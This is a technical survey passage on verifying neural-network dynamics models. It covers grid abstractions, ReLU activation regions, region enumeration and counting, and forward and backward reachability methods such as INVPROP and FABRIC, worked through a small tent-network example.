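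When a cell is split, reusing its bound can give a looser result than recomputing the bound on each half, as in cell B of the tent network. With slope 0, CROWN's upper bound on B is 2x. On the left half, [1/3, 1/2], the maximum of this bound is 1, which is exact. On the right half, the maximum is 4/3, and recomputing the CROWN bound there gives 2 − 2x, which lowers the maximum to 1.

On one benchmark, Harapanahalli and colleagues report a 33% improvement in accuracy in a quarter of the time that the best existing partitioning methods needed. They split boxes along the trajectories from one initial set, but an abstraction has to cover the whole state space, so the savings could differ.

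### Layers and proportions

Multi-layered grids, which Kyle Hsu and colleagues described for controller synthesis in 2018, combine small cells with the simple lookup of a uniform grid. The method keeps several uniform grids of the same space, and both the cell width and the time step double from one layer to the next. It uses coarse cells where they are enough to find a safe control action and finer ones elsewhere. With three layers in three dimensions, one of the coarsest cells replaces 64 of the finest. A neural dynamics model has a fixed time step, so doubling the step means bounding two copies of the network in sequence.

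The proportions of the cells also matter, as the double-pendulum abstraction by Weber, Rungger and Reissig showed. For example, in a simple model, a position p increases by the speed v at each step and v stays the same. If the cells are η_p by η_v, the box around a cell's image is η_p + η_v by η_v, and it meets 2(2 + η_v/η_p) cells on average. Square cells therefore have six successors on average, while cells of the same area that are four times as long in position as in speed have 4.5. The longer cells locate the position less precisely, which may matter near an obstacle.

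### Boxes, rotated boxes and polytopes

The enclosure can have a different shape from the cells. In two dimensions, a simple formula gives the number of spurious edges that a box enclosure adds. If a convex image has area a and widths w₁ and w₂, measured in cells, and lies at a random position on the grid, it meets a + w₁ + w₂ + 1 cells on average. The box around it meets w₁w₂ + w₁ + w₂ + 1. The difference, w₁w₂ − a, is the area of the box outside the image, so each cell's worth of that area adds one spurious edge on average.

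If a network rotates a cell by 45°, the axis-aligned box around the image includes one cell's worth of empty space, and on average 1 of 5.8 edges is spurious. If the image is a rectangle at the same angle, four cells long and a quarter of a cell wide, 8 of 16 edges are spurious. A box aligned with the rectangle would remove these edges, but the software would have to test that box against each nearby cell, usually by solving a small linear program. With an axis-aligned box, it only has to divide the ends of the box by η. For the rotated cell, the aligned box requires about six tests to remove one edge.

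A rotated box needs a direction, and a more general polytope needs a list of directions for its faces, called a template. Entesari and Fazlyab derive the template from the network's weights. They write a polytope as Cx ≤ d, where each row of C is the direction of one face. After an affine layer Wx + b, the new directions are the rows of CW†, where W† is the pseudo-inverse of W (the ordinary inverse if W has one). If W is a rotation, the faces turn with the cell and the image is exact. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, its image is flat in some directions, and the method adds a pair of faces for each of them. After a ReLU, it adds faces that require the outputs to be nonnegative. Finally, it removes nearly identical directions and finds the position of each remaining face by branch and bound.

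Each face requires a separate optimisation. For the system with two state variables, the method solved 74 problems, whereas boxes would have needed 24. For the quadrotor, it solved 426 instead of 144 and took 214 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for the guided version of ReachLP. The sets were still tight after 12 steps. An abstraction would require solving a separate set of problems for every cell, so it makes sense to try boxes first and use polytopes only for cells whose boxes are mostly empty.

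General polytopes are awkward to use as cells because they have to fit together without gaps. Changing coordinates before laying out a rectangular grid avoids this problem. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* takes this approach where a coarse grid had left no safe cells.

### Training a network to fit the grid

A network can also be built to suit a partition. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) inserts a fixed layer before the first hidden layer. This layer replaces each state with the lower and upper bounds of its grid cell, so the network's output is the same for every state in the cell. A single evaluation therefore gives the exact output for the whole cell, whatever the network's size or activation functions.

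Tian and colleagues tested this on controllers for seven tasks with two to six state variables, using four networks per task. Their tool, BBReach, verified all 28 cases. Polar, which approximates ordinary networks by polynomials, verified 24. Verisig 2.0, which doesn't support ReLU, could handle only 14 cases and verified 11 of them. Their controllers achieved about the same reward as ordinary ones. But each tool had to analyse networks trained for its own method, so the results compare combinations of training and verification.

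For a neural dynamics model, this would give every cell exactly one successor and the graph no spurious transitions, but the model would predict the same next state from everywhere in a cell. If the physical system stretches a cell to width Lη, even the best constant prediction is off by up to Lη/2. The margin ε must then include this error, and widening the enclosures by ε brings the extra edges back. A milder version would keep only the predicted change x(k+1) − x(k) constant on each cell. The image would then be a shifted copy of the cell, with 2ⁿ successors on average, and the error would depend only on how much the change varies within the cell.

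### A grid in fewer dimensions

Reed and colleagues study a robot with 26 state variables (two position coordinates and 24 laser readings). Even ten cells per coordinate would mean 10²⁶ cells, so they trained an encoder that compresses the state to two numbers and built the grid in that two-dimensional space. Different full states can have the same compressed state and then move to different places, so one compressed state can have a set of possible next states. They bound this set with a Gaussian process fitted to data rather than a neural network verifier. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated confidence of 99.99% or more and depends on assumptions about the smoothness of the dynamics. They also need to translate obstacles and goals safely into the compressed space, so they restrict the encoder to convex functions.

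## Can the linear regions of a ReLU network serve as cells?

A ReLU network divides its state space into polytopes on which it is affine. If these activation regions serve as cells, the enclosure gap δ is zero everywhere, because an affine map sends each polytope to an exactly computable polytope. The regions may still be too large for a proof or too numerous to list.

### Reading a region off the weights

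Take a network with two hidden layers and fix which neurons are on. Let D₁ and D₂ be the diagonal matrices that have a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. While this pattern holds, applying the ReLUs of a layer is the same as multiplying by its matrix, so

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network computes an affine function Cx + d with C = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, and the input to each neuron is also affine in x. A neuron is on when its input is positive and off when its input is at most zero, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality. The region for that pattern is the set of states that satisfy all of these inequalities. Since every state has exactly one pattern, the regions fill the space without overlapping.

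In the tent network, the two halves of the tent are the regions where only the first neuron is on (0 < x ≤ 1/2) and where both are on (x > 1/2). The second neuron is never on alone, since x would have to be both at most 0 and above 1/2. Both neurons are off when x ≤ 0, and the only such point in the domain is 0.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish activation regions from linear regions, the largest connected sets on which the network is a single affine function. A linear region can consist of several activation regions and need not be convex. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has one linear region but two activation regions. Activation regions are convex, which makes them easier to use as cells.

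With such cells, finding an edge no longer requires a neural network verifier. If the source cell is {x : Ax ≤ b} and the target cell is {y : A′y ≤ b′}, there is an edge if some x satisfies

Ax ≤ b and A′(Cx + d) ≤ b′.

This is a linear program with only one unknown per state variable. If the image only touches the target's boundary, the program still gives an edge, so closed polytopes have the same boundary problem as closed boxes. If C is invertible, the image is {y : AC⁻¹y ≤ b + AC⁻¹d}. Otherwise the image is flat in some direction, and its inequalities are harder to find.

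### Exact images of cells that are too large

The tent network maps each of its regions, [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1], onto all of [0, 1]. The two-cell graph therefore has an edge from each cell to itself and to the other. From this graph we can conclude only that the state never leaves [0, 1].

Because each half maps onto the whole domain, the graph has no spurious transitions or finite spurious paths. But the cells are too coarse to distinguish the states that matter. With the three-cell partition, a model checker can prove that every state in B = [1/3, 2/3) moves to C = [2/3, 1]. The two-cell partition can't express this property, because the boundaries of B and C don't coincide with the point where a ReLU switches.

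Cutting the regions at 1/3 and 2/3 solves this. B then consists of two cells, one on each side of 1/2, and both have C as their only successor. In general, one has to cut the regions along the boundaries of goals and obstacles, and then further wherever a proof fails. These cuts require no new analysis of the network, since every piece keeps its region's C and d. But they don't reduce the average number of successors, which stays at about L + 1 per coordinate for a stretching factor L.

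### Crossing from one region to the next

Trying all on/off patterns is hopeless, since a network with N neurons has 2ᴺ of them. Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), the method that Vincent and Schwager used on their pendulum model, finds only the patterns that occur:

1. Evaluate the network at a state inside some region and record which neurons are on.
2. Compute the region's inequalities and its affine map from the weights.
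3. Discard redundant inequalities. To test one, maximise its left-hand side subject to the others. If the maximum doesn't exceed its right-hand side, it is redundant.
4. Each remaining inequality is a face of the region. Cross it by working out the pattern on the other side, and put that pattern in a queue if it is new.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2, until the queue is empty.

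Any two regions in a convex domain are connected through shared faces, so the search finds them all.

Crossing a face of a region can switch more than one neuron. In ReLU(ReLU(x)), for example, both neurons are off for x < 0. Switching on only the first gives a pattern that requires both x > 0 and x ≤ 0, which is impossible. The second neuron must switch too, even though its input is constantly zero on the old region and so can't be used to detect the boundary. Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that identifies which neurons must switch.

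To compute the image of a set, RPM maps each region as it finds it. To compute the preimage of a polytope {y : Ay ≤ b}, it intersects each region with {x : ACx ≤ b − Ad}, which works even if C is not invertible. Partial results are available from the start, so the search can stop at the first unsafe state. On two networks for aircraft collision avoidance that violate a safety property, RPM found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while an exact method that works layer by layer took 5 to 7 seconds. On two networks that satisfy the property, RPM had to complete the search and took about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method.

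Composing 50 steps of the pendulum model gives a single network with 600 neurons and 2,781 linear regions in the initial set. The exact image of this set lies inside it, so a trajectory that starts in the set is back in it after every 50 steps. The preimage of a small neighbourhood of the resting position contains only positive angles, although the real pendulum is symmetric. This asymmetry is an error in the learned model, which an exact analysis can reveal but a sound abstraction would reproduce.

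In a longer paper, Vincent and Schwager applied RPM to larger models. A learned 40-neuron model of an oscillator has 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten. They showed that this model is continuously invertible, so the preimage of a connected set is connected. RPM can therefore skip regions that don't adjoin the part of the preimage already found. With this change, it explored 2,735 regions and took 1 minute instead of 16. Another model combines a camera model, a controller and the motion of a taxiing aircraft in one network. It has only two state variables but 93,298 regions, and finding them took 44 hours.

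### Faster enumeration

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) enumerates regions much faster by processing them in parallel. The second layer cuts each region of the first layer independently of the others, so separate processors can handle the regions without a shared list. The table compares the tool with RPM, with each run limited to one hour.

| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Regions in the domain | RPM (s) | Hyperlyve (s) |
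|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | timeout | 77.6 |
| Lorenz (stability certificate) | 3 | 48 | 8,222 | wrong result | 4.8 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander (spacecraft landing) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin (aircraft formation) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | timeout | 940.2 |

The paper's method is about 44 times faster than RPM on ACAS Xu but slightly slower on LunarLander. The speedup of more than 150 times given in the abstract matches the comparison with a third tool, Relucent, on ACAS Xu.

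The wrong result matters more for an abstraction than the timeouts, because if an enumeration misses a region, some states have no cell and the graph isn't sound. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute the wrong result to the many boundaries that meet at the origin in that network. Their own algorithm also skips any candidate region whose largest inscribed ball is smaller than a numerical tolerance. A trajectory can pass through such a region, so an abstraction would have to keep it or cover it with a neighbouring cell.

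### How many regions there are

With one hidden layer, every neuron switches on a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs. If m − 1 lines are already in place, a new line crosses each of them at most once. The crossings divide it into at most m pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two. Adding up gives at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. For n inputs, the maximum is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

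where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons. For 100 neurons and five inputs this is 79,375,496, far below 2¹⁰⁰ but still a very large graph.

For one hidden layer, training doesn't reduce this number. The formula is exact whenever the hyperplanes are in general position (no two are parallel and no more than n meet at a point), which is practically certain for random weights. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained one-layer networks with 16 neurons and four inputs on different data, and all had 2,517 regions, the number the formula gives.

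In a deep network, each layer can subdivide every region formed by the previous layers. With four layers of 16 neurons and five inputs, applying the formula layer by layer gives an upper bound of 6,885⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ regions. The trained networks had about 5 million regions on average, fewer than the 8.3 million the formula gives for a single layer of 64 neurons.

According to Hanin and Rolnick, a deep neuron creates many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the state moves across the domain. Its input must then oscillate around the switching threshold, which is unlikely with random weights. They prove that, if the network's gradients are not too large and its biases not too concentrated, the average number of regions per unit volume is at most (TN)ⁿ/n!, where T is a constant that doesn't depend on N. They estimate that the whole space contains Nⁿ/n! regions, whatever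 the depth.

Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate holds during training, so they also counted regions as networks trained. A network with three layers of 32 neurons, trained to memorise random labels for points in the plane, started with close to the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 regions and never exceeded a small multiple of that. They counted regions only on lines and planes, so the counts are weaker evidence about higher dimensions.

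The tent network is an exception. Ten copies in sequence have 20 neurons, so the estimate is 20 regions, but there are 1,024 because each copy folds the interval exactly in half. Random weights almost never produce this kind of coordination. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) bounds the number of regions along a line for any network by the product of (width + 1) over the layers, which is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 here. The learned oscillator behaves more like a random network. Its ten-step version has 400 neurons and 33,946 regions, fewer than the estimated 80,000.

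Restricting the count to the domain can reduce it much further. The estimate for LunarLander is 1.8 trillion regions, but only 734 meet its domain. Gaines and Bi searched the whole input space of another network with 128 neurons and eight inputs, and stopped after 8 million regions without finishing. But the size of a network doesn't reliably predict the count. Rejoin has eight inputs, like LunarLander, and four times as many neurons, but almost 9,000 times as many regions meet its domain. Yarbrough and colleagues note that counting the regions is #P-complete even for one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem.

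### Regions or a grid

CROWN is already exact on a grid cell if its bounds show that no neuron switches there. For a model like the learned oscillator, with 248 regions in two dimensions, most cells of a 100 × 100 grid should lie inside a single region, so using regions as cells would gain little. The aircraft model, by contrast, has 93,298 regions, more than nine for every cell of such a grid, so using them as cells would make a much larger graph than the proof may need.

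Regions are also harder to look up than the boxes of a uniform grid, because a program has to search for a region's successors, as it does on any uneven partition. Checking every pair of regions in the aircraft model would require 8.7 billion linear programs, though comparing bounding boxes first would rule out most pairs. Gaines and Bi prove that, in general position, a region has at most 2n faces on average, the same number as a box, so a typical region is no more complicated to describe.

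Enumeration is more worthwhile when one list of regions can serve many queries, for example when the user keeps changing the goals and obstacles or refining the partition. It also makes it possible to prove some "eventually" properties that self-loops would otherwise block. In a region with the map Cx + d, a fixed point solves (I − C)x = d. If the solution lies inside the region and every eigenvalue of C has magnitude below 1, nearby states converge to it. Vincent and Schwager compute a small polytope of such states and extend it backward through the network. If the polytope lies inside the goal, a model checker can count every cell from which trajectories enter it as reaching the goal. These computations can be slow even when the network has few regions. For a pendulum model with 217 regions, computing the set of states from which some torque can keep the pendulum within its limits took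 10 hours.

A compromise that takes less computation is to keep the grid and split a cell only on its unstable neurons, as the exact star-set method does. If three neurons in the first layer are unstable on a two-dimensional cell, their lines cut it into at most seven parts, and the network is affine on each part if no later neuron is unstable there. The parts don't have to become nodes of the graph. The cell gets an edge to every cell that intersects the image of any of its parts, so its edges are exact.

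Another option is to keep the continuous state. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) turns each activation region into a mode of a hybrid automaton, a model with discrete modes and continuous motion inside each one. This keeps the position within a region, but the result isn't a finite graph, so ordinary model checking doesn't apply.

Hanin and Rolnick's proof that the linear regions are convex covers any piecewise linear activation, including leaky ReLU and hard tanh. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh have no linear regions because they are generally curved everywhere. One can approximate such a network by a piecewise linear one and widen the images by the approximation error, or bound it with linear functions on small cells.

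Yarbrough and colleagues combine exact regions with linear bounds for systems that are partly smooth. They check a ReLU stability certificate against smooth equations of motion, some of which include a tanh controller. The certificate is affine within each region, so only the equations of motion need bounds. The verifier computes these bounds on a box around the region, which can be much larger than the region if the region's faces are slanted. A small linear program then restricts the bound to the region, and the method bisects the box only if the tighter bound isn't enough. Certifying a robot arm with four state variables took 3,194 seconds for 3,010 regions, while a simpler system with 10,868 regions took 43 seconds. The smooth part probably accounts for much of the difference, since the arm's tanh controller alone has 256 neurons.

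## Can transitions be computed backward from a target?

One can compute a target's preimage, the set of states that the network maps into the target, instead of computing where each cell can go. A safety proof depends only on the states that can reach the unsafe region, so the rest of the domain can stay in coarse cells.

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives another reason to compute backward. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. If a forward analysis encloses all the robot's possible positions in one convex set, that set includes the obstacle between the two routes, so the safety proof fails. A backward analysis from the obstacle finds that no starting state leads there. An abstraction gains less from this because it already represents the two routes with separate cells.

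### Why preimages are harder to compute

A verifier computes an enclosure by passing a set through the layers in order. It can't always reverse this process, because many layers have no inverse. ReLU maps every negative number to 0, so the preimage of 0 is unbounded, and a singular weight matrix maps lines to single points. A backward computation therefore has to restrict the preimage to the domain.

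A preimage can also consist of separate pieces. In the tent network, the preimage of A = [0, 1/3) is [0, 1/6) together with (5/6, 1]. The smallest interval containing both pieces is the whole domain, so an interval enclosure gives no information. Going back two steps from A gives three intervals, and going back ten steps gives 513, although their total length is still 1/3.

A network that stretches distances going forward shrinks them going backward. The tent network doubles distances on each side of its peak, so the part of a preimage on either side is half as wide as the target. A network that computes 0.8x brings states closer together, so its preimages are 1.25 times as wide as their targets, and 9.3 times as wide after ten steps back. Any excess in the computed set grows by the same factor. Systems that settle to a resting point can therefore be difficult to analyse backward, even though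 they are easy to analyse forward.

### Outer and inner approximations

An outer approximation of a preimage contains every state that may reach the target. A system is therefore proven to avoid an obstacle if none of its starting states lie in an outer approximation of the obstacle's preimage. An inner approximation contains only states that certainly reach the target, so it can be used to prove that a system reaches a goal. It can't be used to prove avoidance, because it may leave out states that hit the obstacle.

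Linear bounds on f provide both an outer and an inner approximation of the preimage. Suppose that L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) on the domain and the target is f(x) ≤ c. Every state in the preimage satisfies L(x) ≤ c, so the states that satisfy this inequality form an outer approximation. Every state with U(x) ≤ c is in the preimage, so these states form an inner approximation.

On the whole domain [0, 1], CROWN's lower bound for the tent network is 0. Its upper bound is 2x with slope 0 and 2 − 2x with slope 1. Together, these bounds give the following approximations:

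| Target | Exact preimage | Outer approximation | Inner approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = [0, 1/3) | [0, 1/6) and (5/6, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1/6) and (5/6, 1] |
| B = [1/3, 2/3) | [1/6, 1/3) and (2/3, 5/6] | [1/6, 5/6] | empty |
| C = [2/3, 1] | [1/3, 2/3] | [1/3, 2/3] | empty |

The inner approximation for A is exact because each upper bound proves that one of the two pieces maps into A. The inner approximations for B and C are empty because a lower bound of 0 can't prove that f(x) is large enough to be in either set. As with forward enclosures, cutting at 1/2 makes all the approximations exact.

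The PREMAP framework (Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang, Marta Kwiatkowska and Huan Zhang, 2025) approximates a preimage by a union of polytopes. It divides the input box, or splits on whether a neuron is on or off, and uses linear bounds to compute a polytope for each part. A union can represent a preimage made of separate pieces, which a single box or polytope cannot.

### Linear programs over a relaxed network

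BReach-LP, the basic method of Rober, Everett and How, computes outer approximations for a system with known linear equations, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + c, and a neural controller that chooses u(k). For one step back from a target, it works as follows:

1. Ignore the controller and allow any input within the control limits. Minimising and maximising each state variable with a linear program gives a box that contains every state from which some allowed input leads to the target.
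2. Use CROWN to bound the controller by linear functions on this box.
3. Solve the linear programs again with the input restricted to lie between these bounds. This gives a smaller box, which still contains the preimage.

BReach-LP goes back further by using each box as the next target, so errors accumulate as they do in a forward analysis with one box per step. ReBReach-LP solves another series of linear programs to tighten the boxes. Rober and colleagues report that this makes the estimates up to 88% less conservative. They also proved a linearised ground robot safe in a case where two forward methods failed.

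One can also divide the box from step 1, carry out steps 2 and 3 on each part, and take the union of the results. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) choose the parts with a guided method that reduces the excess faster than uniform splitting. They also extend the approach to known nonlinear equations, which they bound with piecewise linear functions and analyse with mixed-integer programs.

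Splitting the input space helps most when the preimage is not convex. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, show this on a small classifier with two inputs. They used 40 half-planes to enclose the inputs that the classifier confidently treats as familiar. A mixed-integer solver took 1,562 seconds and produced a set 1.47 times as large as the true one. Their method, INVPROP, took 3.8 seconds but produced a set 4.39 times as large. When they split the input space into four quadrants, INVPROP took 12 seconds and produced a set 1.14 times as large.

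### When the dynamics are the network

BReach-LP assumes that the equations of motion are known and only the controller is a network. Its first step uses these equations and the control limits to narrow down the states the system could have come from. A neural dynamics model has no such equations, so the search must start from the whole domain, where many neurons are unstable.

Bounding the change f(x) − x instead can often narrow the search. If no coordinate changes by more than r in one step, every state that moves into a cell lies within r of that cell. A single forward analysis of the domain provides r. For the network that moves every state 0.3 to the right, the change is always 0.3, so the preimage of [5, 6) is [4.7, 5.7). For the tent network, the change ranges from −1 to 1/2, so the bound doesn't rule out any states. The method should work best for models with short time steps.

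The relaxation also matters more with a neural dynamics model, because the whole next state passes through the relaxed network, whereas with known equations an error in the controller's bounds affects the next state only through the input. But a ReLU model needs no separate approximation of nonlinear equations, and a mixed-integer program can represent it exactly. Reachable Polyhedral Marching computes exact preimages of such models one activation region at a time.

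### Using the target to tighten the bounds

Ordinary bound propagation uses only the constraints on the input. In a backward query, these constraints are very loose because the input can be almost anywhere in the domain. INVPROP also uses the constraint that the output must lie in the target.

For example, to bound the preimage of C in the tent network from below, we can use the fact that every state in it satisfies 2/3 − f(x) ≤ 0. For any γ ≥ 0, adding γ times this quantity to x can only make it smaller, and f(x) ≤ 2x, so

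x ≥ x + γ(2/3 − f(x)) ≥ x + γ(2/3 − 2x).

With γ = 1/2, the right-hand side is 1/3, exactly the lower end of the preimage. The upper bound 2 − 2x gives the upper end, 2/3. As with the slopes α in α-CROWN, every allowed γ gives a valid bound, so INVPROP can search for a good γ with gradient steps on a graphics processor, without a linear programming solver.

The output constraint also tightens the bounds on hidden neurons, and better bounds in one layer can improve those in earlier and later layers, so the algorithm passes over the network repeatedly. Kotha and colleagues illustrate the potential gain with the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) on [−2, 2] and the target [1, 1.02]. The exact preimage is [0, 0.01]. One pass of the linear relaxation gives [−1.2, 0.01], and the next two passes raise the lower end to −0.014 and then −0.004.

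They tested INVPROP on two systems with known linear equations and neural controllers, but combined the equations and the controller into a single ReLU network. The analysis therefore works in the same way for a neural dynamics model. The first system was a point with a position and a speed, and the test went ten steps back from an obstacle. INVPROP analysed copies of the network in sequence, which avoids using each approximate set as the next target. Its outer approximation was 1.46 times as large as the true preimage and took 17.9 seconds. ReBReach-LP took 42.9 seconds, and its approximation was 4,021 times too large. (Part of this difference may come from the shapes, since INVPROP used 40 half-planes and BReach-LP computes boxes.)

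The second was a linearised quadrotor with three position and three speed variables. The combined network had layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 neurons. The aim was to show that a small set of starting states avoids a box-shaped obstacle, and INVPROP bounded the obstacle's preimage only in the three position coordinates. The 2023 comparison gives these results:

| Method | Parts | Volume of outer approximation | Time (s) |
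|---|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP | 1 | 64 | 11.8 |
| ReBReach-LP | 15,625 | 0.064 | 662.2 |
| INVPROP | 1 | 0.0000249 | 213.8 |

Kotha and colleagues report that INVPROP's set is 257 times smaller than the better ReBReach-LP result and that the method is 3.29 times faster. The figures in the table give a set about 2,570 times smaller and a method 3.1 times faster, so one of the volumes or the stated ratio is probably off by a factor of ten. INVPROP performs much better either way. Its main drawback is that tightening every layer takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth, which makes it slow for long sequences of copies.

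### Combining forward and backward analysis

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (March 2026) splits the horizon into F forward steps from the initial states and B backward steps from the target. Proving that the system avoids an obstacle requires every forward enclosure to be disjoint from the obstacle, and the enclosure at step F to also be disjoint from outer approximations of the states that can reach the obstacle within B steps. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires the enclosure at step F to lie inside an inner approximation of the states that reach the goal in B steps.

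FABRIC analyzes systems with known nonlinear equations, a ReLU controller and bounded disturbances. Because of the disturbances, one state can have several possible successors, so FABRIC distinguishes two kinds of backward set. The may-reachable set contains every state with at least one successor in the target, and the must-reachable set contains every state whose successors are all in the target. For a network without disturbances, the two sets are equal.

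*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, a short forerunner by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), defined the preimage only in the "must" sense. This definition is wrong for avoidance because it leaves out states from which only some disturbances lead to a collision. The paper's optimisation problem nevertheless treats the disturbance as a decision variable, so it gives bounds on the may-reachable set.

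**Outer approximations.** The DRiPy algorithm minimises and maximises each state variable with mixed-integer programs. It then repeats this with the resulting box as the domain, because the equations and the controller are easier to bound on a smaller domain. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round shrinks the box's volume by less than 1%. The table compares DRiPy with the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP on five backward steps, using the medium-sized controller for each system.

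| System | State variables | HyBReach-MILP: volume (time) | DRiPy, one round: volume (time) | DRiPy, repeated: volume (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (a cart) | 4 | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.041 (5.2 s) |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

The attitude domain has a volume of about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's set covers 63% of it, and DRiPy's final set covers 0.02%. HyBReach-MILP's set would therefore hardly reduce the number of cells that need refinement. HyBReach-MILP often reached the limit of 900 seconds per solver call, so its sets might be tighter with more time.

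**Inner approximations.** Three methods propose a box of states that reach the goal. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre. CRISP samples states from the outer box and finds the largest box inside the convex hull of those that reach the goal. CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains no failing sample. Sampling cannot prove that every state in the proposed box reaches the goal, so a forward enclosure must confirm it.

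CRISP found the largest certified box for eight of the nine controllers. The earlier tool BURNS, whose results are not certified, found boxes up to 1.7 times as large on TORA but none with positive volume on the other systems. Inner approximations remain difficult to compute in six dimensions. For the medium attitude controller, CRISP took over an hour and a half to find a box with a volume of 0.0007, compared with 1 for the goal. The box's sides average about 0.3, so only fairly small cells would fit inside it.

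The last comparison used the whole strategy. A forward-only analysis proves both arrival and avoidance in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so the fair comparison is with their total. These are again the medium-sized controllers:

| System | Steps forward + backward | Forward only (s) | FABRIC, arrival (s) | FABRIC, avoidance (s) | FABRIC, total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
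| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

FABRIC was 2.2 times as fast as forward analysis on the unicycle, and 3.7 times as fast with the largest controller. It was slower on the other two systems, but on attitude it would still save time for someone who needed only the avoidance proof.

The unicycle result may be flawed because the benchmark's stated domain limits the speed to between −1 and 1, but the initial speed is about 1.5. The stated limits may be a misprint. Backward sets contain only states in the domain, so a forward enclosure outside the domain could not intersect them and would automatically pass that part of the avoidance check. An abstraction avoids this problem if it treats all states outside the domain as unsafe.

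### Exact preimages of recurrent networks

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (March 2026) studies systems in which both the dynamics and the controller are learned networks. It represents sets as hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with linear equations and extra variables restricted to −1 or 1. Each combination of these binary variables can describe a different piece, so a hybrid zonotope can represent a disconnected set exactly.

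The method first computes the set of all pairs (x(1), x(t)), where x(t) is the state at step t of the trajectory from x(1). Restricting x(t) to a target gives the exact preimage, and restricting x(1) to an initial set gives the exact forward set. The same pairs can be reused for any number of targets. For one step of the tent network, the pairs form the two sides of the tent, and one binary variable is enough to tell the two sides apart.

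Each unstable ReLU, counted over all steps up to t, adds one binary unknown, four continuous unknowns and three equations. In an example with two carts, the recurrent networks for the dynamics and the controller had 4 and 8 neurons. With a small initial set, the number of unstable ReLUs grew from 3 at the second step to 9 at the fifth, which allows up to 512 pieces. A backward analysis usually has to cover the whole domain, where more ReLUs are unstable. In the paper, forward analysis is therefore generally preferred for safety proofs, and preimages are used to find the unsafe starting states when a proof fails.

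A recurrent network also carries hidden values from one step to the next. The analysis assumes that these start at zero, so its sets describe only the beginning of a trajectory. An edge in a graph, however, must be valid at any time. A sound abstraction would therefore have to include the hidden values in the state, which adds 12 numbers for the carts. The method can also be applied to feedforward networks, which don't have this problem.

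### From preimages to edges

To build a graph backward, one computes an outer approximation of the preimage of each cell q′ and adds an edge to q′ from every cell that intersects this approximation. The graph is sound because any state that moves into q′ lies in the approximation, so its cell gets the edge. The "outside" node consists of 2n half-spaces in n dimensions, so finding all the edges to it takes only 2n backward queries, regardless of the number of cells.

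Building the whole graph this way requires a query for every cell, and each one is usually harder than a forward enclosure. For a safety property, however, only part of the graph is needed:

1. Put the unsafe cells and "outside" on a list of targets.
2. Take a target from the list, compute an outer approximation of its preimage, and add every cell that intersects it and has not been on the list before.
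3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.

A trajectory that starts in a cell that was never on the list can never reach the unsafe region. To get there, it would have to move from an unlisted cell into a listed one at some point, but step 2 would have listed the first cell too. The number of queries depends on how many cells may reach the unsafe region, not on the size of the partition, and only the listed cells are worth splitting. If the approximations are too loose, though, the list may grow to include every cell.

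Backward sets can also remove spurious edges from a forward graph. An edge from q to q′ is needed only if the forward enclosure of q intersects q′ and the outer approximation of the preimage of q′ intersects q. On the tent network, CROWN with slope 0 leaves two spurious edges in the forward graph, from A to C and from B to "outside". The outer approximations computed above also leave two, from B to A and from B to itself. Since these are different edges, keeping only those that appear in both graphs leaves exactly the six genuine ones. This includes removing the edge from A to C, which closed boxes could not rule out in the forward direction. The preimage of C begins at 1/3, and this point belongs to B. (Rounding the preimage outward would bring the edge back.)

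The output constraint can also help when a verifier checks a single pair of cells. If B had an edge to "outside", some state in B would have f(x) > 1. The upper bound 2x would then require x > 1/2, and the upper bound 2 − 2x would require x < 1/2. No state satisfies both, so there is no edge, and the verifier doesn't have to split the cell. α,β-CROWN now includes INVPROP for such queries. Kotha and colleagues tested 116 difficult queries about an object-detection network and found that INVPROP raised the number proved within five minutes from 48 to 54.

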